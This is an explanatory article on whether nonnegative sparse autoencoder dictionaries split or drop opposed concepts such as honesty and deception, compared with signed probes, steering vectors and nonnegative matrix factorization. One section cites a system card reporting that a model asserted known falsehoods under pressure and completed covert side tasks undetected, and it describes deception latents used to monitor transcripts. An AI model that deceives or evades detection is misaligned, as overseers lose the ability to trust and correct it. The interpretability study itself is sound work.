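# Whether nonnegative feature dictionaries distort how models represent opposed concepts such as honesty and deception

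## Feature dictionaries, probes and the role of the sign

A feature dictionary is a large set of directions that researchers use to break a language model's internal state into parts a person can name, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "error in code". A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually learns the dictionary. It measures how much of each direction is present, and in standard designs that amount can't be negative. Linear probes and steering vectors, which researchers use for much the same purposes, don't have this constraint, so a probe for honesty can give honest text a positive score and deceptive text a negative one. Some researchers think the constraint distorts how SAEs represent opposed concepts, while others think it is partly what makes those representations readable.

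### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. For each token it holds a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and each layer of the network adds another vector to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this running sum, called the residual stream, as a shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. Here, an activation means the vector for one token at one layer. Its individual entries are hard to interpret because the same entry often responds to several unrelated topics, so researchers look for directions in the whole space.

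Behind that move lies the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a concept corresponds to a direction: adding a multiple of the direction to an activation pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept, subtracting it pushes the behaviour away, and projecting the activation onto the direction measures roughly how strongly the concept is present. In the strong form of the hypothesis every activation x is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions φ:

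x ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Barez and colleagues let each weight α be any real number, so the hypothesis itself allows negative weights. They treat the hypothesis as an approximation that works in some settings. Probes and steering succeed for many concepts, but researchers have found representations that need several interacting dimensions or a nonlinear description.

A further assumption, superposition, is that models represent many more concepts than an activation has dimensions. The concepts' directions then cannot all be orthogonal, so an activation will have small positive or negative projections on many directions whose concepts are absent. A negative projection may therefore mean that the opposite of a concept is present, or it may be interference from other concepts.

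### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations after the model itself is finished. It has an encoder, a nonlinearity and a decoder:

z = σ(Wx + b_e)

x̂ = Dz + b

The matrix W has one row for each dictionary entry. The encoder takes the dot product of that row with the activation x and adds a constant from b_e to get the entry's pre-activation. The nonlinearity σ then sets most pre-activations to zero, which gives the sparse vector z. The decoder multiplies each value in z by the matching column of D, which is a direction in activation space, then sums the results and adds a constant vector b, the offset, to get the reconstruction x̂. Training makes x̂ close to x while keeping few values in z above zero. A latent is one column of D together with its value on a given token, and it may or may not match a human concept.

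In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token.

Only z must be nonnegative. The entries of W and D can have either sign, so a latent's direction can point anywhere in the space, but the latent cannot contribute a negative multiple of that direction. Nonnegative matrix factorization, an older related method, also requires the directions to be nonnegative.

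The common designs differ in σ. Take four latents with the pre-activations (2.0, 0.6, 0.3, −3.0):

| Function | Rule | Resulting z |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Keep positive values, set the rest to zero | (2.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0) |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | Set everything below a positive threshold to zero | (2.0, 0.6, 0, 0) |
| TopK, k = 1 | Keep the k largest values, set the rest to zero | (2.0, 0, 0, 0) |

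The last entry has the largest magnitude of the four, but all three functions set it to zero, just as they would −0.1.

With TopK, the erasure is nearly a by-product of ranking pre-activations by value instead of by magnitude. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied TopK to OpenAI's GPT-4 and added a ReLU to guarantee nonnegative values. They found that the ReLU made no visible difference to training, since the k largest of so many pre-activations are almost always positive. AbsTopK, a recent variant, ranks by magnitude and would keep the −3.0 first. Nonnegative designs remain standard. For example, the main SAEs in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, a 2026 audit of the tools that practitioners use, all use JumpReLU. They come from Gemma Scope 2, a public collection for Google's Gemma 3 models.

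*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) motivates JumpReLU with a latent whose pre-activation is high when its concept is present and low, though not always negative, when the concept is absent. For such a latent, the small positive values that a plain ReLU lets through are false alarms, and a negative value, such as the erased −3.0, means only that the concept is absent. This description fits "Golden Gate Bridge" well, since it has no opposite, but it is less obviously right for a concept that has one, such as honesty.

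### What zero means

When every latent is zero, the reconstruction equals the offset b. A latent at zero therefore adds no movement away from b along its direction, but b need not be a point that a person would call neutral.

The 2025 paper *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* proves that the best b for a purely linear autoencoder, one with no σ, is the average activation. But in the nonnegative case, with the rest of the SAE in the equations above held fixed, the squared error is smallest when b equals the average activation minus the average contribution of the latents. Latent values are never negative, so a latent's contributions cannot cancel out over the data. If a latent is active on a tenth of all tokens with a value of 5, it shifts b away from the average by 0.5 against the latent's direction. The offset b therefore tends towards the point where the latents are off.

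The same line in a model's activation space can look one-ended or two-ended depending on where the SAE puts zero. Suppose that deceptive text sits at 1 on such a line, ordinary text at 4 and honest text at 6. If the SAE's offset is at 4, deceptive text lies at −3 and honest text at +2, and a nonnegative dictionary needs two latents with opposite directions to cover both. If the offset is at 1, the three positions become 0, 3 and 5, so one latent covers the whole line and its zero means "deceptive". If the offset is at 6, a single latent pointing the other way covers the line, and its zero means "honest".

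Real activations lie far from the origin, and ignoring this has visible effects. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, studied the direction that separates prompts a model refuses from prompts it answers. A common way to remove refusal is to set the activation's component along this direction to zero. They object that there is no reason to treat the origin as the absence of refusal, since most behaviours in a network are normally present to some degree. In the recurrent network Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, zeroing the component produced gibberish, while setting it to the average for answered prompts produced coherent text that complied. This experiment covers only one model and one behaviour, but the argument against zeroing does not depend on either.

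The offset also affects which latents get used. Some designs subtract b from x before encoding and add it back afterwards. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, examine what happens in these designs while b is still far from the average activation. Each pre-activation then has a constant part, which depends on how the latent's encoder row lines up with the average, and a part that varies with the token. Their example is an activation with one entry near 1,000 on every input. A latent that gives this entry a weight of +0.01 receives +10 from it and is always active, while a latent with a weight of −0.01 receives −10 and is never active. Latents that are never active can stay dead throughout training. The problem was worst in protein and vision models, and Simon and colleagues could train an SAE with no dead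 latents for every language model in their main comparison. Still, the mechanism shows that a pre-activation can be negative for reasons unrelated to the opposite of a concept.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes how a latent's encoder row, bias and activation function together determine which inputs activate it. A ReLU latent is active for inputs on one side of a flat boundary and outputs zero for all inputs on the other side, however far they are from the boundary.

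### Probes, differences in means and steering vectors

A probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled activations. It computes a score w·x + c for each activation x, where the vector w and the constant c are learned from the training examples, and classifies the activation by whether the score is above or below zero. Both the score and the entries of w can be positive or negative.

A simpler way to get a direction is to subtract averages. For honesty the difference in means is

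r = (average activation on honest examples) − (average activation on deceptive examples)

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (November 2026) applies the same formula to refused and answered prompts to get a vector r. Swapping the two groups changes r to −r, so the vector has a sign by construction, but which end is positive is only a convention.

Researchers steer a model by replacing x with x + αr while the model runs. A positive α pushes x towards the first group and a negative α pushes it towards the second. The vector r can be a difference in means or a column of D from an SAE. Researchers can subtract an SAE column too, because nonnegativity constrains only the coefficients that the encoder produces for an activation.

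These signs need as much care as the SAE's zero. Any two groups of text yield a difference in means. Subtracting the average for tax law from the average for cats gives a result with a "tax law" end, even though tax law is not the opposite of cats. A negative reading also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing, describes probes for emotion concepts, with the readings on plain factual questions subtracted. On a set of questions about the model's own circumstances, the probe for joy read −0.004. This means the joy representation was slightly weaker than on the factual questions, but it does not show that joy's opposite was present.

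A probe can restore a sign that an SAE has removed, because the probe's weights can be negative. Gao and colleagues test whether a dictionary contains a known concept by fitting a probe to one latent at a time, over 61 classification tasks. In such a probe, a latent for deception can count as evidence against honesty. But they fit these probes to pre-activations, which still have their signs. If a deception latent is zero after σ on both honest and ordinary text, a probe can't use it to tell the two apart, whatever the weight.

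### Four things "distort" could mean

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue in *AbsTopK* that nonnegativity either splits a concept with two opposite ends into separate latents or discards one of the ends. These are different faults, and "distorting a concept" can also refer to two others. Evidence for one of the four often doesn't support another.

Lost reconstruction, the gap between x and x̂, is the easiest to measure. Every sparse dictionary has this gap, signed or not, so the question is how much of it the sign rule causes. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Error figures from different papers are not always directly comparable. Gao and colleagues divide the error by the error of always guessing the average activation, while Zhu and colleagues divide it by the squared length of the activation, which gives a smaller number for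 the same error when the average is far from the origin.

A nonnegative dictionary may instead represent a concept with two latents. If a signed dictionary would give a direction d the value −3, a nonnegative dictionary can give a second latent, with direction −d, the value 3, and the reconstruction is identical. This requires an extra latent and loses the information that the two latents, which may be thousands of places apart under unrelated labels, are opposite ends of one line. That information matters only if the model treats them as one line, which cannot be determined from the dictionary alone.

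The dictionary may also lack one pole, with a latent for honesty and none for deception. This usually makes the reconstruction of deceptive text worse, but not always. In the invented example with the offset at 1, one honesty latent reconstructs all three kinds of text along the line, but someone searching for a latent that becomes active on deception would find none.

In the last sense, the distortion lies in how people interpret the dictionary. They may read a zero on a deception latent as a sign of honesty, when it shows only that the activation did not cross the latent's threshold. They may also set the latent to zero and expect the model to be honest, when the edit only moves the reconstruction to the offset along that direction. Users can make these mistakes even if the dictionary has lost no information, and careful users can avoid them even if it is badly fragmented. This sense matters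 most for safety work and is the hardest to measure.

### Why honesty and deception

Researchers already use both SAE latents and signed vectors to study honesty and deception. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used contrasting pairs of examples to find SAE latents for a list of concepts that included deception. It then flagged training transcripts on which a latent's highest value reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. This procedure uses only the high end of a latent. In the same investigations, Anthropic steered the model with vectors that have both a positive and a negative direction, which it built from contrasting sets of prompts.

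Errors here would also be serious, because a developer that cannot rely on what a model says has good reason to want to check its activations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than the company's recent models. It more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low. It was also among the most capable models the company had tested at finishing covert side tasks undetected.

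Honesty and deception are a harder pair to analyze than "male" and "female", the example Zhu and colleagues use, which at least look like alternatives on one scale. Deception requires intent, so a false statement may just be an error, and honesty may be a trait of its own or only the absence of deception. Templeton and colleagues found latents for lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet but warned against reading much into their existence, because knowing about lies differs from telling them. For the same reason, Anthropic had to discard groups of flagged transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character acted it out.

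## The argument that nonnegativity splits one concept into two

Zhu and colleagues start from the finding that a difference in means, one of the simplest directions a researcher can compute, steered models better than SAE latents in some earlier comparisons. They suspect that one reason is that SAE latents can't be negative. If a model stores gender or sentiment as a single quantity that can be positive or negative, one nonnegative feature can't represent both signs.

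### Sparse coding was signed first

SAEs descend from sparse coding, a technique from the 1990s that describes each data vector as a sum of a few dictionary directions, with coefficients that could be negative. Hoyer's *Non-negative sparse coding* (2002) described the standard method as one in which features both add and subtract, and proposed a version without subtraction. Unlike an SAE, Hoyer's version also required the data and the directions to be nonnegative.

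Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) make the same historical point in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* to support their own signed SAE. The history shows that a sparse dictionary can work without a nonnegativity constraint, though signed coding isn't better just because it is older.

### From sparse coding to an SAE in one step

Zhu and colleagues derive the standard SAEs from sparse coding to find out exactly where the rule enters. For a given dictionary D and offset b, sparse coding looks for the z that minimizes

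½‖x − (Dz + b)‖² + λR(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. R is a penalty on codes that aren't sparse, and λ sets its weight.

The proximal gradient method solves this problem by alternating two moves. It first shifts z in the direction that reduces the error fastest, which gives a vector u that usually has no zeros in it. It then replaces u with a nearby vector that has a lower penalty:

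prox(u) = the z that minimizes ½‖z − u‖² + λR(z)

A proper solver repeats the two moves many times. Zhu and colleagues take them once, starting from z = 0 with a step size of 1. The first move then gives u = Dᵀ(x − b), the dot product of every dictionary direction with the centred activation. Finally, they let training choose the matrix and the constant freely, so that W replaces Dᵀ and b_e replaces −Dᵀb:

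z = prox(Wx + b_e)

This is the SAE encoder, with prox in place of the nonlinearity σ. Choosing an activation function therefore amounts to choosing a penalty R.

Their central lemma gives the penalty R behind each of the three common functions. In every case, R consists of a sparsity term and a second term that is zero when all values of z are nonnegative and infinite otherwise. The table shows what each sparsity term produces with and without the second term.

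| Sparsity term | With z ≥ 0 | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the absolute values in z | ReLU, shifted by λ | Soft thresholding: move each u towards zero by λ, from either side |
| Number of nonzero values in z | JumpReLU with threshold √(2λ) | Keep u if its absolute value is at least √(2λ) |
| At most k nonzero values allowed | TopK | AbsTopK |

The JumpReLU row is easy to check by hand. For a single latent with pre-activation u, keeping the value adds λ to the loss and setting it to zero adds u²/2, so keeping it gives the lower loss once |u| passes √(2λ). With λ = 0.125, the threshold is 0.5. For a pre-activation of −3.0, setting it to zero adds 4.5 and keeping it adds only 0.125, so the sparsity penalty is far too small to remove it. It becomes zero only because of the rule z ≥ 0, since zero is the nonnegative number closest to −3.0.

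AbsTopK is TopK without the nonnegativity constraint. It keeps the k entries of u with the largest absolute values, including their signs, and sets the others to zero. For the pre-activations (2.0, 0.6, 0.3, −3.0) and k = 2, TopK returns (2.0, 0.6, 0, 0) and AbsTopK returns (2.0, 0, 0, −3.0). The encoder matrix, decoder and offset keep the same form, and training minimizes only the reconstruction error because k already fixes the sparsity. The operation has long been known in signal processing as hard thresholding. Zhu and colleagues point out that JumpReLU could also be given a second, negative threshold, and Wieciech and colleagues later built a similar SAE.

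The derivation is approximate, because one step from zero solves the sparse coding problem only crudely. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) doubt that the near-linear encoder of an ordinary SAE can learn the solutions a full solver would find, even when the dictionary is known. More importantly, the lemma shows where the sign rule enters, but not that it does any harm. Zhu and colleagues put the rule into R because ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK all have nonnegative outputs, and any other property of those outputs could be put into R in the same way. An argument that the rule does harm must also assume that some concepts really are single signed quantities.

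### The algebra of splitting

Suppose that a model does represent a concept this way, along a direction d of length 1 with a coefficient α that is positive at one pole and negative at the other. A signed dictionary needs one latent, with the value α, while a nonnegative one needs an opposed pair:

αd = z₁d + z₂(−d), with z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0

The equation holds whenever z₁ − z₂ = α. For α = −3 the values (0, 3) work, and so do (1, 4) and (2, 5), but a sparse code will use the first of these because it has only one active latent. In general the sparsest choice is

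z₁ = max(α, 0) and z₂ = max(−α, 0)

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the outcome in their conference slides with a dictionary that lists "positive sentiment" and "negative sentiment" as two separate entries.

A pair of ReLU latents can carry out the split exactly. *Deeply-Sparse Signal rePresentations (DS²P)* (2018) gives the identity behind it, in which signed soft thresholding of a number u equals

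ReLU(u − λ) − ReLU(−u − λ)

Two latents with opposite encoder rows and the same threshold compute the two terms, and their opposite decoder directions supply the minus sign. Together they therefore contribute the same vector to the reconstruction as one signed latent. A pole is missing only when there is a single ReLU latent, which computes just the first term.

The same trick works for a whole dictionary. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding*, Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016) take an arbitrary signed code over a dictionary D and move its negative values, with their signs flipped, onto a negated copy, −D. The resulting nonnegative code over [D, −D] reconstructs the same vector with the same number of active latents, and they conclude that nonnegativity does not change the model's expressiveness.

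A nonnegative dictionary with an opposite for every entry can reconstruct everything that the signed one can. Zhu and colleagues write that the standard designs discard half of the representation space, which is a fair description when the dictionary's directions are already fixed, because each latent then reaches only half of its line. Training chooses the directions, though, and it sometimes finds opposite pairs. *CDLNet* (2021), a paper on image restoration, notes that ReLU image networks learn filters in pairs of opposite sign, and *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes antipodal pairs among the frequently active latents of SAEs.

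Zhu and colleagues also state that a standard SAE "must allocate two distinct dictionary atoms" to such a concept. This is too strong, because it holds when the SAE's offset lies between the two poles but not when the offset is at one of them.

The premise that opposites share one signed coefficient also has less support than it first appears to have. One example used to motivate it is the old word-vector result that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". This result is equally compatible with one signed coefficient and with two nonnegative ones. The arithmetic works if gender is one signed direction, but it also works if male and female are unrelated directions at right angles. In that case, "king" is royal + male and "queen" is royal + female, so subtracting male and adding female turns the first into the second, and a dictionary with a latent for each has not split one concept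 into two. A difference in means is no better as evidence, as the example of cats and tax law showed.

### What the second latent costs

Where a concept does lie on one signed line, the most measurable cost of splitting it is width, the number of latents in the dictionary. Wieciech and colleagues count it as follows. Let a nonnegative dictionary have H latents, one for each feature of the data, and let a fraction p of those features come in exactly opposed pairs. A signed dictionary needs one latent for each pair and one for each unpaired feature:

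(1 − p)H + pH/2 = H(1 − p/2)

Nelson and colleagues write that opposed directions cut a dictionary's capacity in half in practice, but by this count the width halves only if every feature has an opposite (p = 1).

Signed latents may also need extra parameters. The design of Wieciech and colleagues is a variant of the gated SAE, which decides whether a latent is active separately from how large its value is. It adds three numbers per latent, two for the thresholds on either side of zero and one for a second scale. In their implementation the encoder reuses the decoder's directions, so an ordinary latent has roughly n parameters, where n is the length of an activation. The signed dictionary is smaller overall when

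(1 − p/2)(n + 3) < n, which means p > 6/(n + 3)

The last line of the derivation in their appendix has a 2 where the algebra gives 6. For n = 2048, the value in both models they studied, the break-even point is about 0.29%, or 96 latents (48 pairs) in a dictionary of 32,768. A simpler version of their design, with one extra number per latent, breaks even at 0.10%. By the same reasoning, AbsTopK, which adds no extra numbers, breaks even with a single pair.

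The threshold is low because three numbers are very few beside 2,048, and it marks only the point where the saving begins. At p = 1%, a signed dictionary is only 0.5% narrower. The size of the benefit depends on p, which nobody knows for a real model because nobody has a list of its true features. Wieciech and colleagues measured how many of their trained latents were active on both sides of zero, but they warn that this number is neither an upper nor a lower bound on p. A signed latent can also have unrelated features on its two sides, and in a blinded audit they rarely found an opposition that a judge could name.

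They also calculate how much error such packing introduces. Suppose two features never occur together, are equally common and equally strong, and have directions with cosine c, where c is zero or negative. If one signed latent represents both, even the best line loses an average fraction (1 + c)/2 of their squared length.

| Cosine between the two directions | Share lost with one signed latent |
|---|---|
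| −1 (exact opposites) | 0% |
| −0.8 | 10% |
| −0.5 | 25% |
| 0 (unrelated) | 50% |

The argument for merging two latents into one signed latent is strong when their directions are exact opposites, but it weakens quickly as the angle between them falls below 180 degrees. If the directions for honesty and deception had a cosine of −0.5, two separate latents would preserve a good deal of information that one signed latent would lose.

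The effects on naming and search are harder to quantify. The two halves of a split concept can end up with unrelated labels because researchers usually label each latent from the texts on which it is most active. But someone who suspects that a latent has an opposite can find it in a single pass over the decoder, by computing the latent's cosine with every other direction. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so a value of −0.95 stands out. A value of −0.4 is also far from chance, but the two latents could be halves of one concept or merely related.

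The split causes more trouble for a researcher who doesn't suspect it. Moving an activation from +2 to −3 along d requires changing one number in a signed dictionary, but in a nonnegative one it requires setting the first latent to zero and raising the second to 3. A researcher who knows only about the first latent will set it to zero and stop there, so the activation won't reach −3.

### Coherence and unique answers

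Nelson and colleagues add an argument from the theory of dictionary learning. They are concerned that two SAEs trained on the same data often end up with different dictionaries and codes. If researchers want to treat latents as facts about a model, separate training runs should at least agree, except on the order of the latents and which end of each is positive. Classical theory guarantees such agreement only for dictionaries whose directions are sufficiently distinct.

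The usual measure of distinctness is mutual coherence, μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary. Papyan and colleagues give the standard result: a code is the unique sparsest one if its number of nonzero values is below

½(1 + 1/μ)

With μ = 0.1 the limit is 5.5, so the guarantee covers codes with up to five active latents. The measure ignores the sign of the cosine, so an exactly opposed pair has μ = 1, the largest possible value. The limit is then 1, and the number of active latents must be below it, so the guarantee covers no code with an active latent. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives a sharper test that has the same result. It uses the spark of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. Codes with at most k nonzero values are unique only if the spark exceeds 2k. The directions d and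 −d sum to zero, so the spark is 2, which does not exceed 2k even when k = 1.

These theorems allow coefficients of either sign, which matters when two latents are exact opposites. If a signed dictionary contains both d and −d, the vector −3d has two equally sparse codes, −3 on the first latent or +3 on the second. Requiring nonnegative coefficients excludes the first code. The construction of Papyan and colleagues extends this to the whole doubled dictionary, [D, −D]. A sparsest nonnegative code over [D, −D] never uses both members of a pair, because subtracting the smaller coefficient from both would give the same vector with fewer active latents. Each such code therefore corresponds to exactly one signed code over D, and the sparsest nonnegative code is unique exactly when the sparsest signed code is. Nelson and colleagues say only that opposed pairs leave it unclear whether the classical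 theory applies, and for exact pairs the loss is mainly a convenient proof of uniqueness rather than uniqueness itself.

When two directions are nearly but not exactly opposite, a small change in the activation can correspond to a large change in the code. Suppose two unit vectors have a cosine of −0.99. Their sum is about 0.14 long and at right angles to the line they were supposed to cover. Nonnegativity permits setting both latents to about 7.1, which produces a vector of length 1 in that unrelated direction. A penalty on the size of the values would discourage such codes, but TopK limits only how many latents are active.

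Nelson and colleagues prove their guarantee under a condition that rules out pairs of nearly opposite latents. The condition requires a combination of latents to have roughly the same length as its code, so that ‖Dz‖² stays between (1 − δ)‖z‖² and (1 + δ)‖z‖² for some small δ. To make this practical, they check only the sets of latents formed by pooling the active latents of two independent samples. A pair with cosine −0.99 forces δ up to at least 0.99, even if the two latents are never active on the same token. If one is active on an honest answer and the other on a deceptive one, pooling those two samples is enough to break the condition. Nelson and colleagues' first change to the standard SAE is to replace TopK with AbsTopK, which removes the need for such pairs.

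## The argument for nonnegative parts

The best-known case for nonnegativity comes from image analysis and predates SAEs. *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Lee and Seung, 2001) describes how to break a table of nonnegative numbers into components that can only be added together. Two years earlier, Lee and Seung had used this technique, nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF), to break photographs of faces into pieces that looked like noses, eyes and mouths. They credited the result to allowing only addition, since people usually think of parts as adding up to a whole. If the same reasoning holds for a language model's activations, the nonnegativity constraint helps make SAE latents readable, and removing it could make them less readable.

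### The face experiment

The 1999 experiment used 2,429 hand-aligned frontal photographs of faces, each 19 by 19 pixels. Each photograph is therefore a list of 361 nonnegative brightness values. Each of three methods approximated every face as a weighted sum of 49 components. A component is also a list of 361 values, so it can be viewed as a picture.

Vector quantization uses exactly one component per face, with a weight of one, so its components were typical whole faces. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses all 49 components for every face, requires them to be at right angles, and lets both their weights and their pixels be negative. Its components looked like distorted faces, and many had no obvious meaning on their own because a face appeared only after large positive and negative contributions cancelled.

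NMF can also combine several components, but neither the weights nor the pixels can be negative. Each component covered a small region, such as a mouth or a nose in one of several shapes and positions. Each face used only some of the components.

Lee and Seung also tried NMF on text, which is closer to the case of language models. They counted how often each of 15,276 words appeared in 30,991 encyclopedia articles and factored the counts into 200 components. The article on the US Constitution was largely the sum of a component containing "supreme" and "court" and another containing "president" and "congress". The word "lead" appeared in one component with "copper" and "steel" and in another with "person", "rules" and "law". Lee and Seung thought PCA suited text badly, partly because it gives documents negative amounts of a topic.

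### How the factorization works

Let each column of a matrix X be one image or document. NMF looks for a matrix D of components and a matrix Z of weights that

minimize ‖X − DZ‖², with every entry of D and Z at least zero

D and Z have the same roles here as the decoder and the latent values in an SAE. Lee and Seung start with positive values and alternate between two updates, in which × and / act on each entry separately:

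Z ← Z × (DᵀX) / (DᵀDZ)

D ← D × (XZᵀ) / (DZZᵀ)

In the first update, DᵀX measures how well each component matches the data, and DᵀDZ measures how well each component matches the current reconstruction. A weight grows if its component matches the data better than it matches the reconstruction, and shrinks if the reverse is true.

For example, the components (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), with current weights of 2 and 0.5, reconstruct the four-pixel image (1, 1, 1, 1) as (2, 2, 0.5, 0.5). Both components have a dot product of 2 with the image, and their dot products with the reconstruction are 4 and 1. The update multiplies the first weight by 2/4 and the second by 2/1, so both become 1 and the reconstruction is exact.

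Because every factor is nonnegative, no entry can become negative. The rule is equivalent to gradient descent with a separate step size for each entry, and Lee and Seung prove that neither update increases the error. The problem is convex in D alone and in Z alone but not in both together, so the updates may not reach the global minimum, and two runs can end with different components.

### Why a ban on subtraction favours parts

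Three four-pixel images show the mechanism. The first two pixels of each image represent eyes and the last two represent a mouth. One image has only eyes, one has only a mouth, and one has both. If PCA doesn't first subtract the average image, it finds the components "whole face", (1, 1, 1, 1), and "eyes minus mouth", (1, 1, −1, −1), up to scale. NMF with two components finds "eyes", (1, 1, 0, 0), and "mouth", (0, 0, 1, 1).

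| Image | Weights on "whole face" and "eyes minus mouth" | Weights on "eyes" and "mouth" |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes only: (1, 1, 0, 0) | ½, ½ | 1, 0 |
| Mouth only: (0, 0, 1, 1) | ½, −½ | 0, 1 |
| Both: (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both factorizations are exact, but the signed one produces the image with only eyes by adding half of a whole face and then canceling the mouth, so the last two pixels are ½ − ½ = 0. Someone who looked only at the first component would conclude that the image contained a face with a mouth.

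NMF can't do this because its components and weights are never negative. A pixel's value is the sum of the component values at that pixel, each multiplied by its weight. If the sum is zero and no term is negative, every term must be zero. Any component that contributes to the eyes-only image must therefore be blank where the mouth would be. Zeros in the data thus force zeros into the components, and a component with many zeros covers only a small region.

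This explanation works only if the data, the weights and the components are all nonnegative. If the components can have negative entries, a zero in the data no longer forces anything to be zero.

### Conditions for finding the true parts

Zeros in the data also affect whether NMF has a unique solution. Suppose the collection contained only (2, 2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2, 2), so that every image had some eyes and some mouth. "Eyes" and "mouth" would still reconstruct both images, but so would the two images themselves used as components, and the objective would not favour either pair.

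Donoho and Stodden, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, treat this as a problem in geometry. The nonnegative combinations of a set of components form a cone, which has to contain all the data and must itself lie in the region where all pixel values are at least zero. When every data value is strictly positive there is room to spare, and many cones fit. They then give three conditions under which they argue that only one does:

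- Every image is a nonnegative sum of parts, each of which can appear in several positions.
- For each part in each position there is a pixel that is lit by that part in that position and by nothing else. This condition is separability.
- The collection contains every combination of positions.

To test the theory, they drew 256 images of a stick figure with a torso and four limbs, each limb in one of four positions. NMF recovered all 16 combinations of limb and position. It failed to isolate the torso, which breaks the theory's conditions because it appears in every image. Faint copies of the torso also appeared in several of the limb components.

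Their uniqueness theorem is slightly too strong as stated. Two limbs with two positions each give only four images, and the theorem uses four components, so the whole images can serve as the components of another exact nonnegative factorization. This isn't possible for the stick-figure collection, which has 256 images but only 16 limb components.

These conditions are hard to meet in language models. Separability would require each concept to have an entry in the activation that responds to it and to no other concept, but researchers see the opposite when they inspect individual entries. Complete sampling is also infeasible, since even 100 concepts that are each on or off have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. The torso problem is milder for an SAE, because its offset can absorb whatever is present on every token.

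Donoho and Stodden count the stick figure's raised arm and lowered arm as separate parts, even though the two can't occur together and a person would describe them as two values of one variable. Each part has a weight that is positive when the part is present and zero when it is absent. On this view, a dictionary with one latent for honesty and another for deception does not distort how the model represents these concepts.

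### Sparsity and the on and off channels

Nonnegativity doesn't always produce parts, even on faces. Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints*, reproduced Lee and Seung's result on the same photographs, but plain NMF returned whole faces on a second collection, the ORL faces. Earlier researchers had attributed the difference mainly to the ORL images being less carefully aligned.

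Hoyer's remedy was to control sparsity directly, with a measure that runs from 0, when all entries of a vector are equal in size, to 1, when only one is nonzero. Requiring the components to have a sparsity between 0.5 and 0.75 turned the ORL components into local parts. On the photographs that Lee and Seung had used, Hoyer instead set the sparsity of the weights to 0.8 and left the components unconstrained. This gave whole faces, because each active component had to account for more of the image. An SAE also makes the weights sparse without requiring the directions to be sparse.

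A smaller experiment from Hoyer's 2002 paper shows how sparse weights can favour combinations. The data were sums of six single-bar and four double-bar patterns on a 3 by 3 grid. Plain NMF with six components found only the single bars, which were enough because a double bar is the sum of two single ones. Nonnegative sparse coding, which adds a penalty on the total of the weights, found all ten patterns, because a double-bar component describes a double bar with one weight instead of two. Whether a double bar counts as a part or a whole is partly subjective, but the sparsity penalty in an SAE with spare latents similarly favours giving frequent combinations their own latents.

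In another experiment, Hoyer filtered patches of natural photographs so that each pixel held a contrast, positive where the patch was brighter than its surroundings and negative where it was darker. NMF can't accept negative data, so Hoyer replaced every pixel with two nonnegative values, an "on" channel for positive contrasts and an "off" channel for the size of negative ones. A pair of opposed latents splits a signed coefficient in the same way, but Hoyer made the split deliberately and before any learning. The retina does something similar. *Modeling Receptive Fields with Non-Negative Sparse Coding*, which introduced the experiment, defends nonnegativity partly on neurophysiological grounds, and a neuron's firing rate cannot be negative.

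Plain NMF represented the split patches with round blobs. When Hoyer required the weights to have a sparsity of 0.85, the components became edges and lines at various angles, like the features that cells in the early visual system respond to. Sparse weights therefore produced small local features on these patches, although they had produced whole-face components on faces.

The experiment is a good precedent for the defenders, since the method still learned useful structure spanning both halves of a split axis. For example, an edge component combines "on" pixels along one side with "off" pixels along the other. But Hoyer knew which "on" and "off" channels belonged together and could subtract one from the other to display the results, whereas an SAE does not provide these pairings.

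### How much of the argument applies to SAEs

The methods differ in what they require to be nonnegative:

| Method | Data | Components or directions | Weights or latent values |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Either sign | Either sign, at right angles | Either sign |
| NMF | Nonnegative | Nonnegative | Nonnegative |
| Semi-NMF | Either sign | Either sign | Nonnegative |
| Standard SAE | Either sign | Either sign | Nonnegative and sparse |
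| AbsTopK | Either sign | Either sign | Either sign, sparse |

A standard SAE is closer to semi-NMF than to NMF. Chris Ding, Tao Li and Michael Jordan proposed semi-NMF for data that contain negative numbers, and it requires only the weights to be nonnegative. It differs from an SAE mainly in that it has no encoder and solves for each data point's weights directly, whereas an SAE computes them in one pass.

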